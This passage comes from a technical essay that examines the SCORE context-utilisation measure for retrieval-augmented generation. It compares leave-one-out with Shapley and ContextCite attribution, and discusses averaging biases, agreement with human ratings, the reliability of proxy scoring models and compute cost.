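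2. Compute the probability $p$ of the original response with the sentences that remain.
3. Repeat this, usually 32 times, and convert each probability to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear formula better than a number confined between 0 and 1.
4. Fit the formula
$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_j w_jx_j,$$
where $x_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was present and 0 if it was not. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score.

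The fit uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. The number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number.

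The linear formula has the same problem as the Shapley value, because it gives the claims in both pairs the same weight. Leaving aside the log-odds and the lasso, a claim's weight is the average confidence when it is present minus the average when it is absent. This is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for a duplicate and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for a Wilson claim. The formula's errors do differ. With both claims present, it predicts 0.7 for the duplicates and 0.5 for the joint evidence, while the true figure is 0.6 in each case.

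As the number of copies grows, each copy's weight falls faster than its Shapley value. A copy makes a difference only if random deletion has removed all the others. With five copies, this happens one time in 16, so each copy would get a weight of 0.4/16 = 0.025, compared with a Shapley value of 0.08 and a leave-one-out drop of 0. In 32 random deletions, an evaluator would expect to see all five copies missing only once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that the linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few deletions and checking whether the formula predicts their results.

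The formula nevertheless worked well on ordinary text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of them question sets and one a set of news articles to summarise, with responses from two small models. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of each statement in the response fell. With 32 random deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out overall. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of deleting one sentence, so ContextCite can beat it only when several are deleted at once, which is where overlap and cooperation matter. ContextCite's fitting method also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, a common method of approximating Shapley values, especially when the number of deletions was small.

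In the King Crimson question, one of the published examples, the two highest weights, 7.96 and 5.17, went to a sentence about Wilson's album and a sentence listing the musicians he had worked with. These are the right sentences, but the weights alone don't show whether the model needed both or whether each would have helped by itself.

### How leave-one-out compares with Shapley methods

Recent comparisons of leave-one-out with Shapley values have given mixed results, partly because they test different things. The argument from duplicates, by contrast, suggests that leave-one-out should do much worse in practice.

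Patel and colleagues wanted to divide payments among the websites behind a search engine's answer. They took 295 questions from three collections, with six sources for each question, and two annotators marked which sources were relevant. To compute leave-one-out and exact Shapley values, they generated a new answer from each reduced set of sources and had a language model grade it. SCORE instead keeps the answer fixed.

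Their own method, MaxShapley, doesn't remove anything. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is found by taking the best rating in the set for each point and adding these ratings together. Shapley values for this measure are easy to calculate exactly. If two sources support a point with ratings of 0.9 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better source keeps the remaining 0.3, so they get 0.6 and 0.3.

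MaxShapley identified the relevant sources better than leave-one-out in all three collections. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need two facts, the Jaccard index between MaxShapley's top-ranked sources and the annotators' choices was 0.88. This index is the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as computing exact Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP used about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

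Grading whole answers was also unreliable. Two answers that meant the same to human readers got average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. Differences that large would add noise to both leave-one-out and exact Shapley values, and they may explain why MaxShapley agreed with the annotators better than exact Shapley values did on two of the collections. Using a fixed answer removes this source of noise.

This is good evidence that MaxShapley finds supporting sources, but it is little evidence of which sources influenced the model. In the terms of Worledge and colleagues, MaxShapley is a corroborative method. It would give the same scores even if the model had produced the same answer entirely from parametric knowledge. The annotators' labels also mark relevance, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge is different from Shapley attribution.

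MaxShapley's measure also handles duplicates better than joint evidence. It uses the best single source for each key point, so it can't credit two sources that support a point only in combination. This isn't a problem for the King Crimson question if the answer is split into one point about the band and another about the album, but some conclusions don't split that way.

Chen and colleagues ran a tighter comparison. They trained a small neural network to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question, then used the same network to compute both leave-one-out scores and approximate Shapley values. Only the rule for dividing credit changed. The two rules did almost equally well at ranking supporting sentences above distractors:

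| Test set | AUROC, Shapley | AUROC, leave-one-out | Seconds, Shapley | Seconds, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.784 | 0.779 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| MS MARCO, full | 0.773 | 0.773 | 89.6 | 47.2 |
| MS MARCO, smaller set | 0.720 | 0.718 | 72.8 | 66.6 |

The near-tie is more striking because the network had been trained to give supporting sentences high Shapley values, so if either rule had an advantage, it was the Shapley value.

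Chen and colleagues also hid five sentences in a long text and counted how often all five were among the top-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the text. Leave-one-out succeeded 68.5% of the time on average. Shapley values succeeded 65.5% of the time when estimated from 50 random orders and 68.7% when estimated from 500. Each order requires about as many evaluations as the whole leave-one-out procedure, so the Shapley estimate needed roughly 500 times as many evaluations to match it.

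The result reversed when Chen and colleagues built an example around duplicates. The question asked for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who had issued it. Two sentences gave the new dose of 8 mg, two named the medical officer who had issued it, and four were about unrelated matters such as hallway lights. Under leave-one-out, the four useful but duplicated sentences scored between −0.1 and 0.1, much like the unrelated ones, which scored −0.1 or 0. Under the Shapley value, the duplicated sentences scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Another useful sentence, which said that the old dose no longer applied, had no duplicate and scored 1.2 under leave-one-out and 1.3 under the Shapley value.

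This single example was written to expose the fault, so it shows that the fault can happen, not how often. The benchmark results suggest that exact duplication was uncommon in the benchmark, or at least rarely changed the ranking. Retrieved web pages that copy one another may be a harder case, and tests with planted evidence measure performance on such collections directly. The network that judged usefulness was also a stand-in with about 3 million parameters, so the results compare two ways of dividing credit and don't measure a language model's reliance on its context.

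The number of evaluations matters more when each one requires running a full language model. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) limits its Shapley approximation to ten runs per document. At ten runs per claim, 40 claims would take 400 runs, compared with 41 for leave-one-out.

Such a budget doesn't guarantee much precision. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the error from sampling random orders. At 95% certainty, for 40 claims and a confidence between 0 and 1, the limit is about 0.54 with 50 orders and 0.12 with 1,000. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about 150,000 orders, or six million runs. Actual errors are usually far smaller than these worst-case figures, but the relative drops that Shomee and colleagues found average only 1% to 2%. Using an approximate Shapley value could easily replace an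 exact measurement of a small drop with a noisy one.

Leave-one-out therefore remains reasonable for a carefully deduplicated list of claims. If duplicates remain, the simplest remedy is to group claims that state the same fact and delete one group at a time. This takes little compute and measures the effect of each fact, but the evaluator has to decide which claims belong together.

### Averaging over the answer

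Averaging can make a strong effect look weak even when the claims don't overlap. SCORE averages twice, first over the tokens of the answer and then over the claims.

As the earlier example of a 200-token answer showed, a large change in one token can nearly vanish. If the token's probability falls to a tenth and the others stay the same, the relative drop for an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$1-10^{-1/n}.$$

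This is about 21% for 10 tokens and 2.3% for 100.

Shomee and colleagues say that the geometric mean avoids length bias. This is a fair description of the confidence itself, but it isn't generally true of the drops in confidence when a claim is removed. If a claim affects a fixed share of the tokens, say one in ten, the drop is the same at any length. If it affects only one name or figure, the drop is almost inversely proportional to the answer's length. A generator that adds three paragraphs to the same correct answer will then get a lower CU, even if it used the evidence in the same way.

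The same drop can also result from different effects. A relative drop of 2.3% in a 100-token answer could mean that one token became ten times less probable, or that every token became 2.3% less probable. If the one token is the name of a county or the height of a flood, the claim may have determined the most important word in the answer. A small fall in every token's probability would probably leave the text unchanged. Effects can also cancel within an answer. If one token becomes ten times less probable, another ten times more probable, and the rest stay the same, the drop is 0.

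Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a sentence as relevant to a statement if removing it changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. On SCORE's scale, halving the probability is a relative drop of only 0.7% for a 100-token statement, but 6.7% for a 10-token one. A fixed threshold for a "meaningful" relative drop would therefore treat short and long answers quite differently.

Scoring each sentence separately, as Bouke did, avoids some of this. Randl and colleagues go further, calculating a separate score for each document and each token of a fixed answer. On 200 questions with five passages each, their scores identified influential context much better than ContextCite's did. They attribute the difference to ContextCite treating the output as a whole. ContextCite can also score a chosen sentence or phrase of the response, so the comparison covers only one way of using it.

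### Averaging over the claims

Suppose removing one claim causes a relative drop of 20% and removing any of the others has no effect. The relative CU is 4% if the list has five claims and 1% if it has twenty. A search system that added fifteen irrelevant claims to the list of five would therefore lower the score by three quarters, even though the answer and its dependence on the useful claim were unchanged.

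A fall from 4% to 1% is sensible if the average measures how much of the retrieved text was useful, because the second list contains much more useless text. But the fall is misleading as a measure of how much the answer relied on retrieved text. Shomee and colleagues describe the average as a summary of how effectively the model uses the retrieved context, but most of the change here comes from the search system.

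A model that relies heavily on its context is also likely to produce small averages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences are relevant to a given statement, even in long contexts. If only three of forty claims matter, 37 of the effects being averaged are about zero.

The CU also depends on how finely the extractor divides the text. If one of five claims is essential, with an absolute drop of 0.4, and removing any of the other four has no effect, the CU is 0.4/5 = 0.08. If the extractor splits the essential claim into two halves and the answer needs both, each half has a drop of 0.4 and the CU rises to 0.8/6, or about 0.13. Splitting one of the other four claims instead would lower the CU.

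Overlap and joint effects among claims change the average much more than any of these. Suppose twenty claims together raise the confidence from 0.2 to 0.6.

| How the claims combine | Drop for each claim | CU | Average Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty state the same sufficient fact | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Each adds 0.02 independently | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The answer needs all twenty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

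The retrieved text improves the answer by the same amount in each row, but the CU ranges from 0 to 0.4 because it mostly reflects how easily losing a single claim would damage the answer. Replacing the drops with Shapley values wouldn't make the average more informative. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, so their average is (0.6 − 0.2)/20, which an evaluator can calculate from two runs, one with all the claims and one with none. The extra computation that Shapley values require is useful only for comparing individual claims.

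Drops with opposite signs also cancel, so two claims with relative drops of 5% and −5% give the same average as two claims that the model ignored, even though both had an effect. Reporting the positive and negative drops separately avoids this and requires no further measurements. The claim with the negative drop may have misled the model, but confirming that requires separate evidence.

Averaging the absolute values of the drops is a poorer solution. Deleting almost any text changes the probabilities a little, and these small changes would raise the average and keep it above zero even for a model that ignored its context.

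### Reading a zero, a small average and a large drop

A drop of zero means that the scoring model's confidence didn't change when this claim was removed and the others were kept. The claim may have been useless, another claim may have contained the same fact, or the fact may already have been stored in the model's parameters. An evaluator can rule out duplication by deleting every claim that contains the fact. If confidence still doesn't change, the other two explanations remain possible, and only a test that changes the model's stored knowledge or the content of the text can distinguish them.

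We can conclude even less from a small average. A relative CU of 1% could come from twenty claims with drops of 1% each, or from one claim with a drop of 20% and nineteen with no drop. In the second case, the answer may well have depended on a single sentence. The individual drops distinguish the two cases, so there is little reason to publish the average without them. Comparing the averages of two systems makes sense only if their answers are of similar length and their lists contain similar numbers of claims.

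A large drop is the most informative of the three results. Duplicates, prior knowledge and long answers all tend to push the drop towards zero, so a large drop is good evidence that the probability of the answer depends on that claim, given the rest of the list. But relative drops can't be read as shares of the credit, because they can add up to more than 100%. In the King Crimson example, each of the two claims has a relative drop of 67%.

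## Scores on real retrieved documents and their match with human ratings

Shomee and colleagues calculated CU for 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 each answered every question from five retrieved abstracts, and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, supplied the token probabilities.

The abstracts are real, but the questions come from templates. For each question, Shomee and colleagues randomly chose one of seven hazards, a US location prone to it, one of 40 professions and a time frame. The combinations can be odd. In the ice-storm example, a wastewater treatment specialist asks about coastal protection in Richland County, South Carolina, which is inland. The search returned abstracts on engineering in cold regions, rising seas in the Canadian Arctic and hurricane damage in North Carolina, among others.

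Poor matches like these are common in real retrieval. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) used commercial search engines to find evidence on 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites. About half of the passages took no clear position or weren't enough to settle the claim. A good model would ignore much of what such a search returns, and that alone would keep CU low.

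The scores were indeed low:

| Generator | Scoring model | Mean CU | Range of CU | Mean relative CU | Range of relative CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | 0.004 | −0.001 to 0.024 | 1.63% | −0.17% to 9.82% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3 | 0.004 | 0.000 to 0.019 | 1.74% | −0.51% to 9.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | 0.003 | −0.001 to 0.014 | 1.34% | −8.56% to 6.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Qwen3 | 0.003 | −0.001 to 0.015 | 1.39% | −0.74% to 7.35% |

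Shomee and colleagues conclude that most retrieved claims help, because the means are positive and few values are negative. They interpret the highest values as a sign that the answer depended heavily on a few claims, and −8.56% as a sign that some claims did harm.

### Claims or answers

CU is by definition an average over all the claims for one answer, but this interpretation treats the extremes as single claims. The numbers also look like averages. Five abstracts should yield at least five claims per answer, so GPT-4o's answers would involve more than 7,000 claims in total. If the first row described single claims, none of those deletions would have raised the confidence by more than 0.17%. That is hard to believe. So low a maximum is more plausible for averages, in which small rises and falls would largely cancel.

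If the extremes are averages, the conclusions about individual claims don't follow. Suppose an answer has 20 claims. Removing one lowers the confidence by 40% in relative terms, and removing any of the others raises it by 0.5%. The relative CU is about 1.5%, close to the means in the table, even though 19 of the 20 claims made the answer less probable.

The highest value, 9.82%, is also poor evidence that an answer depended on only one or two claims. With 20 claims, the relative drops would have to add up to 196%. No single drop can exceed 100%, so at least two claims must have contributed. Two claims could account for the whole total only if removing either one eliminated nearly all of the confidence. It is more likely that many claims had an effect.

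The lowest value, −8.56%, is even harder to interpret. With 20 claims, it could mean that each was mildly unhelpful, or that removing a single claim nearly tripled the confidence. A simpler explanation is that Llama gave the answer such low confidence, perhaps because the text was garbled or oddly formatted, that a change of about a thousandth looked large. Dividing an answer's CU by its relative CU gives its confidence with all claims in the prompt. No CU in that row is lower than about −0.0015, so this answer's confidence must have been below 0.02, compared with roughly 0.2 for a typical answer. When Qwen3 scored the same Gemini answers, its lowest value was −0.74%. The −8.56% is therefore weak evidence that any retrieved claim did harm.

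The table supports the conclusion that, for a typical answer, the positive drops outweigh the negative ones. The individual drops would show how many claims helped, but Shomee and colleagues' public repository contains only the questions, answers and specificity results. Its README mentions neither claim-level scores nor a script for computing CU.

### A drop of 1% to 2% in a long answer

In an answer of several hundred tokens, an average drop of only 1% to 2% can reflect a large effect on a few words. Research on long documents suggests that the influence of distant text is often concentrated in this way.

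Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, compared the probability of each token given all the preceding text with its probability given only a short stretch of it, such as the last 64 tokens. In a collection of US government reports, the full text made fewer than 10% of tokens more than seven times as probable, and the probability of most tokens changed little.

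Fang and colleagues studied perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, which is 1 divided by SCORE's answer confidence. Across a range of models, perplexity over all tokens had almost no correlation with performance on tasks involving long documents. But when they measured it over only the tokens that depended on distant text, the correlation was −0.96, so lower perplexity went with better performance.

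This problem affects SCORE less because SCORE compares the same answer with and without a claim. The unaffected tokens therefore can't change which claim has the largest drop, but they make it harder to tell whether a 1% drop is large.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Short-Context Dominance*. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of the predictions they tested needed at most the last 96 tokens. They tested only tokens that the model had predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so their sample may contain too few of the surprising names and figures for which retrieval is most useful.

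Teacher forcing probably strengthens the effect in SCORE, because the scoring model is given the answer so far. Once the fixed answer contains "freeze-thaw", the model can predict "cycles" with little help from a retrieved claim. A claim that prompted a whole paragraph could therefore affect the probability of only the paragraph's first few words.

A mean drop of 1% to 2% is therefore compatible with strong reliance. It may also be compatible with very little, because Shomee and colleagues don't report the drop from deleting a claim that can't have mattered. They could measure this by adding a claim from another question's abstracts to each list and then deleting it. If those drops also averaged 1%, most of the reported effect would come from disturbing the prompt, but if they averaged zero, even a mean of 1% would be meaningful.

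Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how much a baseline can matter. In one of their tests, a model cited all of the passages before they altered them and 79% to 90% afterward. Without the baseline, the later rate would look like a strong effect of the alteration.

### What the annotators could see

Shomee and colleagues also compared CU with human judgement. Ten annotators each rated ten of 50 question-answer pairs, so each pair was rated by two people. They saw the user's profile, the question, the answer and the five abstracts, and rated from 1 to 10 how far the model had used the retrieved sources. The form also asked about the answer's relevance and described a 10 as "highest relevance/utilization" for both questions, which may have blurred the difference between them.

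Rating the answers was difficult because the full set averaged around grade 18 (postgraduate level) on a readability scale based on US school years, and the annotators had to compare the answers with scientific abstracts. The rank correlation between the two annotators' ratings was only 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They agreed much more often on concrete questions, such as whether the sources supported the hazard named in the answer (92% of pairs) or the location (86%). The rank correlation between the human ratings and CU was 0.43 with either scoring model.

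An annotator can see whether an answer matches its sources but not what caused the answer. If GPT-4o had written the ice-storm answer without seeing the five abstracts, and someone had then placed them beside it, the annotators would have had no reason to rate it differently.

Annotators can still make an educated guess. The ice-storm answer gives the title of the ice-jam paper, which a model would be unlikely to do unless the paper was in its prompt. But the same answer includes the claim that freeze-thaw cycles can damage structures, which GPT-4o had surely learned in training.

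Even a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the source it cites. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, a model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. The model may well have read the Ledger article, but its original citation didn't prove that, even though a reader would have found nothing wrong with it. Citations moved like this for 9% to 15% of the sentences they tested on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues devised the test in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They found that up to 57% of citations were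 unfaithful, but they used a different model and counted only answers that repeated the planted words.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg name this difference, calling an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. According to *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), they advise against involving people in tests of faithfulness because faithfulness concerns the model and not its readers. This leaves evaluators without an obvious alternative, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

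A good measure of reliance should sometimes disagree with the annotators. It should be low when a model answers from parametric knowledge that the abstracts happen to confirm, and high when an error comes from misreading an abstract. A correlation of 0.9 with the ratings could therefore be worse than 0.43 if it meant CU only measured how well answers match their sources.

The ratings also cover whole answers, so they can't confirm that CU gave the largest drops to the right claims, or that a claim with a negative drop was distracting.

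### Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other

Shomee and colleagues reply that some disagreement is inevitable in such a subjective task, and that CU matches human ratings at least as well as those ratings match each other. They conclude that CU is a reasonable substitute for human judgement.

The difference between 0.43 and 0.35 could easily be chance. With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.35 runs from about 0.08 to 0.57.

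Even an imperfect score can agree with annotators more closely than they agree with each other, because their ratings contain random errors. Suppose each rating combines a judgement both annotators share with the annotator's own random error. Comparing two annotators involves two sets of errors, while comparing an annotator with an error-free score involves only one. If the annotators' ratings have a correlation of 0.35, a score that captured the shared judgement perfectly would correlate at $\sqrt{0.35}$, or about 0.59, with each of them. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026), a study of how to test automatic scores, likewise notes that a score can outdo an individual annotator when that annotator is noisier than the consensus.

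Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, show how noisy human ratings can make an automatic evaluator look better than it is. They used a large set of sentence pairs for which five people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the people scored 0.70 with each other and a language model scored 0.72 with the majority, so the model looked as good as a person. On the most disputed pairs, the model scored 0.37 and the people only 0.04. On the pairs where all five people agreed, the model scored 0.83. The people scored 1.00 on those pairs by definition, so comparing the two scores isn't fair, but the model still got some clear cases wrong. Shomee and colleagues could run the same check on the pairs their two annotators rated similarly, although they have only 50 pairs, so few would be left.

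Still, a correlation of 0.43 would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with 50 pairs. If 0.43 is the correlation with individual ratings, then under the same simple model of errors, the correlation between CU and the annotators' shared judgement is 0.43/0.59, or about 0.73. CU may therefore track that judgement fairly well. But the shared judgement is probably about how closely the answer matches the abstracts, and the reply doesn't address whether a close match means reliance.

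Human ratings would be more useful if annotators judged individual claims. They could say whether each claim is in the abstracts and whether it supports anything in the answer. Evaluators could then check whether supporting claims have larger drops than the rest. People can answer such questions by reading. Hagström and colleagues asked annotators whether each passage was relevant to a claim and whether it supported or refuted that claim, and agreement was 0.71 on the same kind of scale that Elangovan and colleagues used.

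They then measured the models' use of the passages separately, by how much the models' probabilities changed when they added each passage to the prompt. For real retrieved evidence, the overlap in wording between claim and passage had little correlation with measured use. Overlap is a cruder test of a match than an annotator's judgement, but it is one of the most visible signs a reader has.

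## Scoring with a different model from the one that answered

SCORE takes its probabilities from smaller open models such as Llama 3.1, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the answers, don't provide enough of their own probabilities. A model that stands in for the generator is called a proxy model.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, note that the Claude and GPT-5 models provide no token probabilities, while GPT-4o and Gemini provide them for only a few of the most likely next tokens. That is enough to score a one-word answer such as "true". Scoring a fixed answer of several hundred tokens this way would take a request for almost every token, and would give no probability for any token that wasn't among the most likely. With an open model, one run gives the probability of every token in the answer.

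The drawback is that the score measures how much removing a claim lowers the proxy's confidence in the answer, while the evaluator wants to know how much it lowers the generator's. The generator affects the measured drop only through the words of its answer. If GPT-4o copied an answer from the abstracts and Gemini produced the same words from parametric knowledge, Llama would give both answers the same score.

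The two drops can easily differ because models have learned different facts. Suppose the question is who published *The Origin of Species*, and GPT-4o would answer "John Murray" with a confidence of 0.95 whether or not the prompt contained the publisher claim. A smaller model that hasn't learned this fact might fall from 0.80 to 0.05 without the claim, so its score would wrongly indicate that GPT-4o relied heavily on it. The score can also understate reliance, if the proxy has learned a fact that the generator had to get from the prompt. The generator is usually larger and has learned more facts, so proxies probably overstate reliance more often than they understate it.

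### Agreement among SCORE's proxies

Shomee and colleagues tried five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first compared how confident each model was in the same answer when given the list of claims and when given the full abstracts.

| Proxy model | Correlation, GPT-4o's answers | Correlation, Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
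| Gemma 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Ministral | 0.14 | 0.13 |

They conclude that Gemma and Ministral are unsuitable, and call these models' correlations "insignificant". That word is wrong in the statistical sense. With 1,412 answers, any correlation above about 0.05 is statistically significant, and even the weakest of the four would arise by chance less than once in 80,000 times. The correlations are real but too weak to be useful, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only 3% of the variation.

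The high correlations offer limited reassurance because an answer's confidence depends heavily on its wording, which is the same under both prompts. A proxy whose scores didn't depend on the prompt at all would have a correlation of 1, but all its drops would be zero.

The low correlations are puzzling for the same reason. Even a poor proxy should give an oddly worded answer a low probability under both prompts. Shomee and colleagues suggest that Gemma's and Ministral's probabilities may be badly calibrated, but a technical fault could have the same effect. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that some of Gemma 2's layers attend only to nearby text, and that this and other unusual features change how context spreads through the model. Ministral also has such layers, so one possible cause is that the software mishandles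 them, though SCORE doesn't test this.

Shomee and colleagues also checked whether CU scores from different proxies agree. Scores from Llama and the two Qwen models did, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 across the absolute and relative forms. Correlations between any of these three and either Gemma or Ministral ranged from −0.10 to 0.06. Shomee and colleagues describe the correlations involving Gemma and Ministral as lower but still positive, although about half are negative.

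Gemma and Ministral agreed with each other on absolute CU, at 0.66 for GPT-4o's answers and 0.45 for Gemini's, but only at 0.01 on relative CU. This could happen if both models assigned low probability to the same answers. Their absolute drops for those answers would then be small whatever the claims contained, and dividing by the confidence would remove the similarity. Llama and Qwen still agree after the division, so low probabilities for the same wording can't fully explain their agreement.

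However, these correlations compare averages for whole answers. All the proxies score the same answer with the same list of claims, and a long list full of irrelevant claims lowers CU for every proxy. Two proxies could therefore agree on CU and still disagree about which claims mattered.

Neither check uses the probabilities of GPT-4o or Gemini, so the scores from Llama and Qwen could agree closely and both be wrong about the generator. In the publisher example, two small models that had never learned John Murray's name would both produce scores that wrongly show the generator relying on the retrieved evidence.

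### Testing a proxy against its target

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel introduced proxy scoring for leave-one-out in *AttriBoT* to save computation. Their target models were open, so they could measure the drop in an answer's log-probability under both the target and the proxy. They took answers that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had given to HotpotQA questions, deleted each sentence of the context in turn, and compared the drops under that model with the drops under smaller Llama models. The correlation was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.

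These strong results came from proxies in the same family as the target, with similar designs and training data. The rankings became somewhat less accurate when Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used Mistral or Qwen as a proxy for Llama. SCORE always uses proxies from a different family than its generators.

Chlenski and colleagues ran the direct comparison that SCORE lacks. They used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages each paired with a true-or-false question, so the few probabilities that GPT-4o and Gemini return were enough. For each model, they deleted each sentence of the prompt, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". They compared five open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, with six models run through outside services: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three large Llama models.

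They report agreement as $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. For pairs with one model from each group, the median was 0.67 for the log-odds and 0.40 for the drops, or correlations of about 0.82 and 0.64. Agreement on the drops ranged from 0.03 to 0.56 across pairs.

Models that give the same answers can therefore depend on different sentences. But part of the gap between 0.67 and 0.40 arises because models can easily agree on a plain "true" or "false". When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions with the same correct answer, the median $r^2$ across all pairs of models was 0.41 to 0.50 for the log-odds and about 0.43 for the drops. The effects of deleting a sentence carry over between models only moderately well, about as well as finer differences in confidence do.

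A proxy may still identify the most important sentence. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen2.5 14B's answer, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for a random choice and 63% for a simple word-overlap rule. On the other two thirds, Qwen's top sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, also one of SCORE's proxies, did about as well across the six target models, with matches 70% to 84% of the time on the strongest third of questions and 42% to 48% on the rest.

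A proxy is more trustworthy when one piece of context stands out clearly, so evaluators have reason to be cautious when none does. The proxy's confidence in its answer can't replace this check, because ranking questions by confidence didn't help for any pair tested.

The type of answer may explain why *AttriBoT* found much closer agreement. Using models from the same family doesn't seem to be enough on its own, because the BoolQ drops for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models had an $r^2$ of only 0.56 (a correlation of 0.75). HotpotQA answers are often names or phrases from the context, so deleting the sentence that contains one should make the answer less probable for any model that can copy. BoolQ's true-or-false answers require a judgement about the passage, which models can reach in different ways. SCORE's answers mix copied details with general advice, so its proxies are probably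 most reliable for claims that supply a distinctive name or figure.

Agreement also falls as the deleted pieces get smaller. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median $r^2$ for drops across all pairs fell from 0.45 to 0.17. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared the three most important words for Llama 2 models of different sizes. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.17 to 0.57, where sharing one of the three words gives 0.2 and sharing two gives 0.5. The lowest figures came from LIME, a method based on random deletions, so some of that disagreement may be noise. Claims are closer in size to sentences than to words, which favours SCORE.

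### A proxy that behaves differently

In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether the proxy that behaves most like the generator gives better attributions. They studied AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. For example, an agent might enter a ZIP code in a customer's new address, and an auditor might want to know which earlier step supplied it.

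Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters produced the actions in this test. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues used five model configurations, including Qwen3.5 itself, to rank the earlier steps by importance, and measured how often each model would have chosen the same tool and inputs. Models that reproduced more of the actions weren't consistently better at ranking an action's annotated source near the top, either with leave-one-out or with a faster method the team had designed. Two Granite models reproduced far fewer actions than Qwen3.5 but ranked the sources better with the faster method.

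This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to find the step that supports an action, but it provides little evidence about reliance. Judging a proxy for what Qwen3.5 depended on would require comparing it with the effect of deleting steps from Qwen3.5's own input. The annotations instead mark where the relevant information first took effect in the visible history, which Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues explicitly distinguish from what caused the action inside the model. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, the test is closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution.

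The results still depended on the choice of proxy. On a larger set of actions by GPT-4.1, leave-one-out ranked the annotated source first 45% of the time with a small Qwen3.5 model, 34% with SmolLM3 and 32% with Granite.

### The cost of removing every claim

At 41 runs for an answer with 40 claims, scoring all 2,824 of SCORE's answers would take about 116,000 runs for each proxy.

The cost also grows faster than the number of claims, because a longer list makes every run longer. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2PT$ arithmetic operations to read $T$ tokens. With $m$ claims of $T$ tokens each, the deletions therefore take about

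$$2PTm(m-1)$$

operations, ignoring the question and the answer. Doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the cost.

*AttriBoT* combines several shortcuts. One is to delete whole paragraphs first, then test sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. With 40 sentences in ten paragraphs, an evaluator could delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two whose deletion lowers the answer's score most, and then delete their eight sentences one at a time from a much shorter prompt. Another shortcut is to use a small model to select the most promising sentences and score only those with the large model.

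| Shortcut | Speed-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Store repeated calculations | 2 times in theory, 1.6 measured | Almost unchanged |
| Test paragraphs before sentences | In theory, up to the number of sentences per paragraph | A paragraph's drop correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' drops |
| Replace the 70-billion model with an 8-billion one | About 9 times in theory | Drops correlated at 0.94 |
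| Let the 8-billion model choose ten sentences | In theory, up to about 9 times for long contexts | Kept 85% of the most influential sentences |
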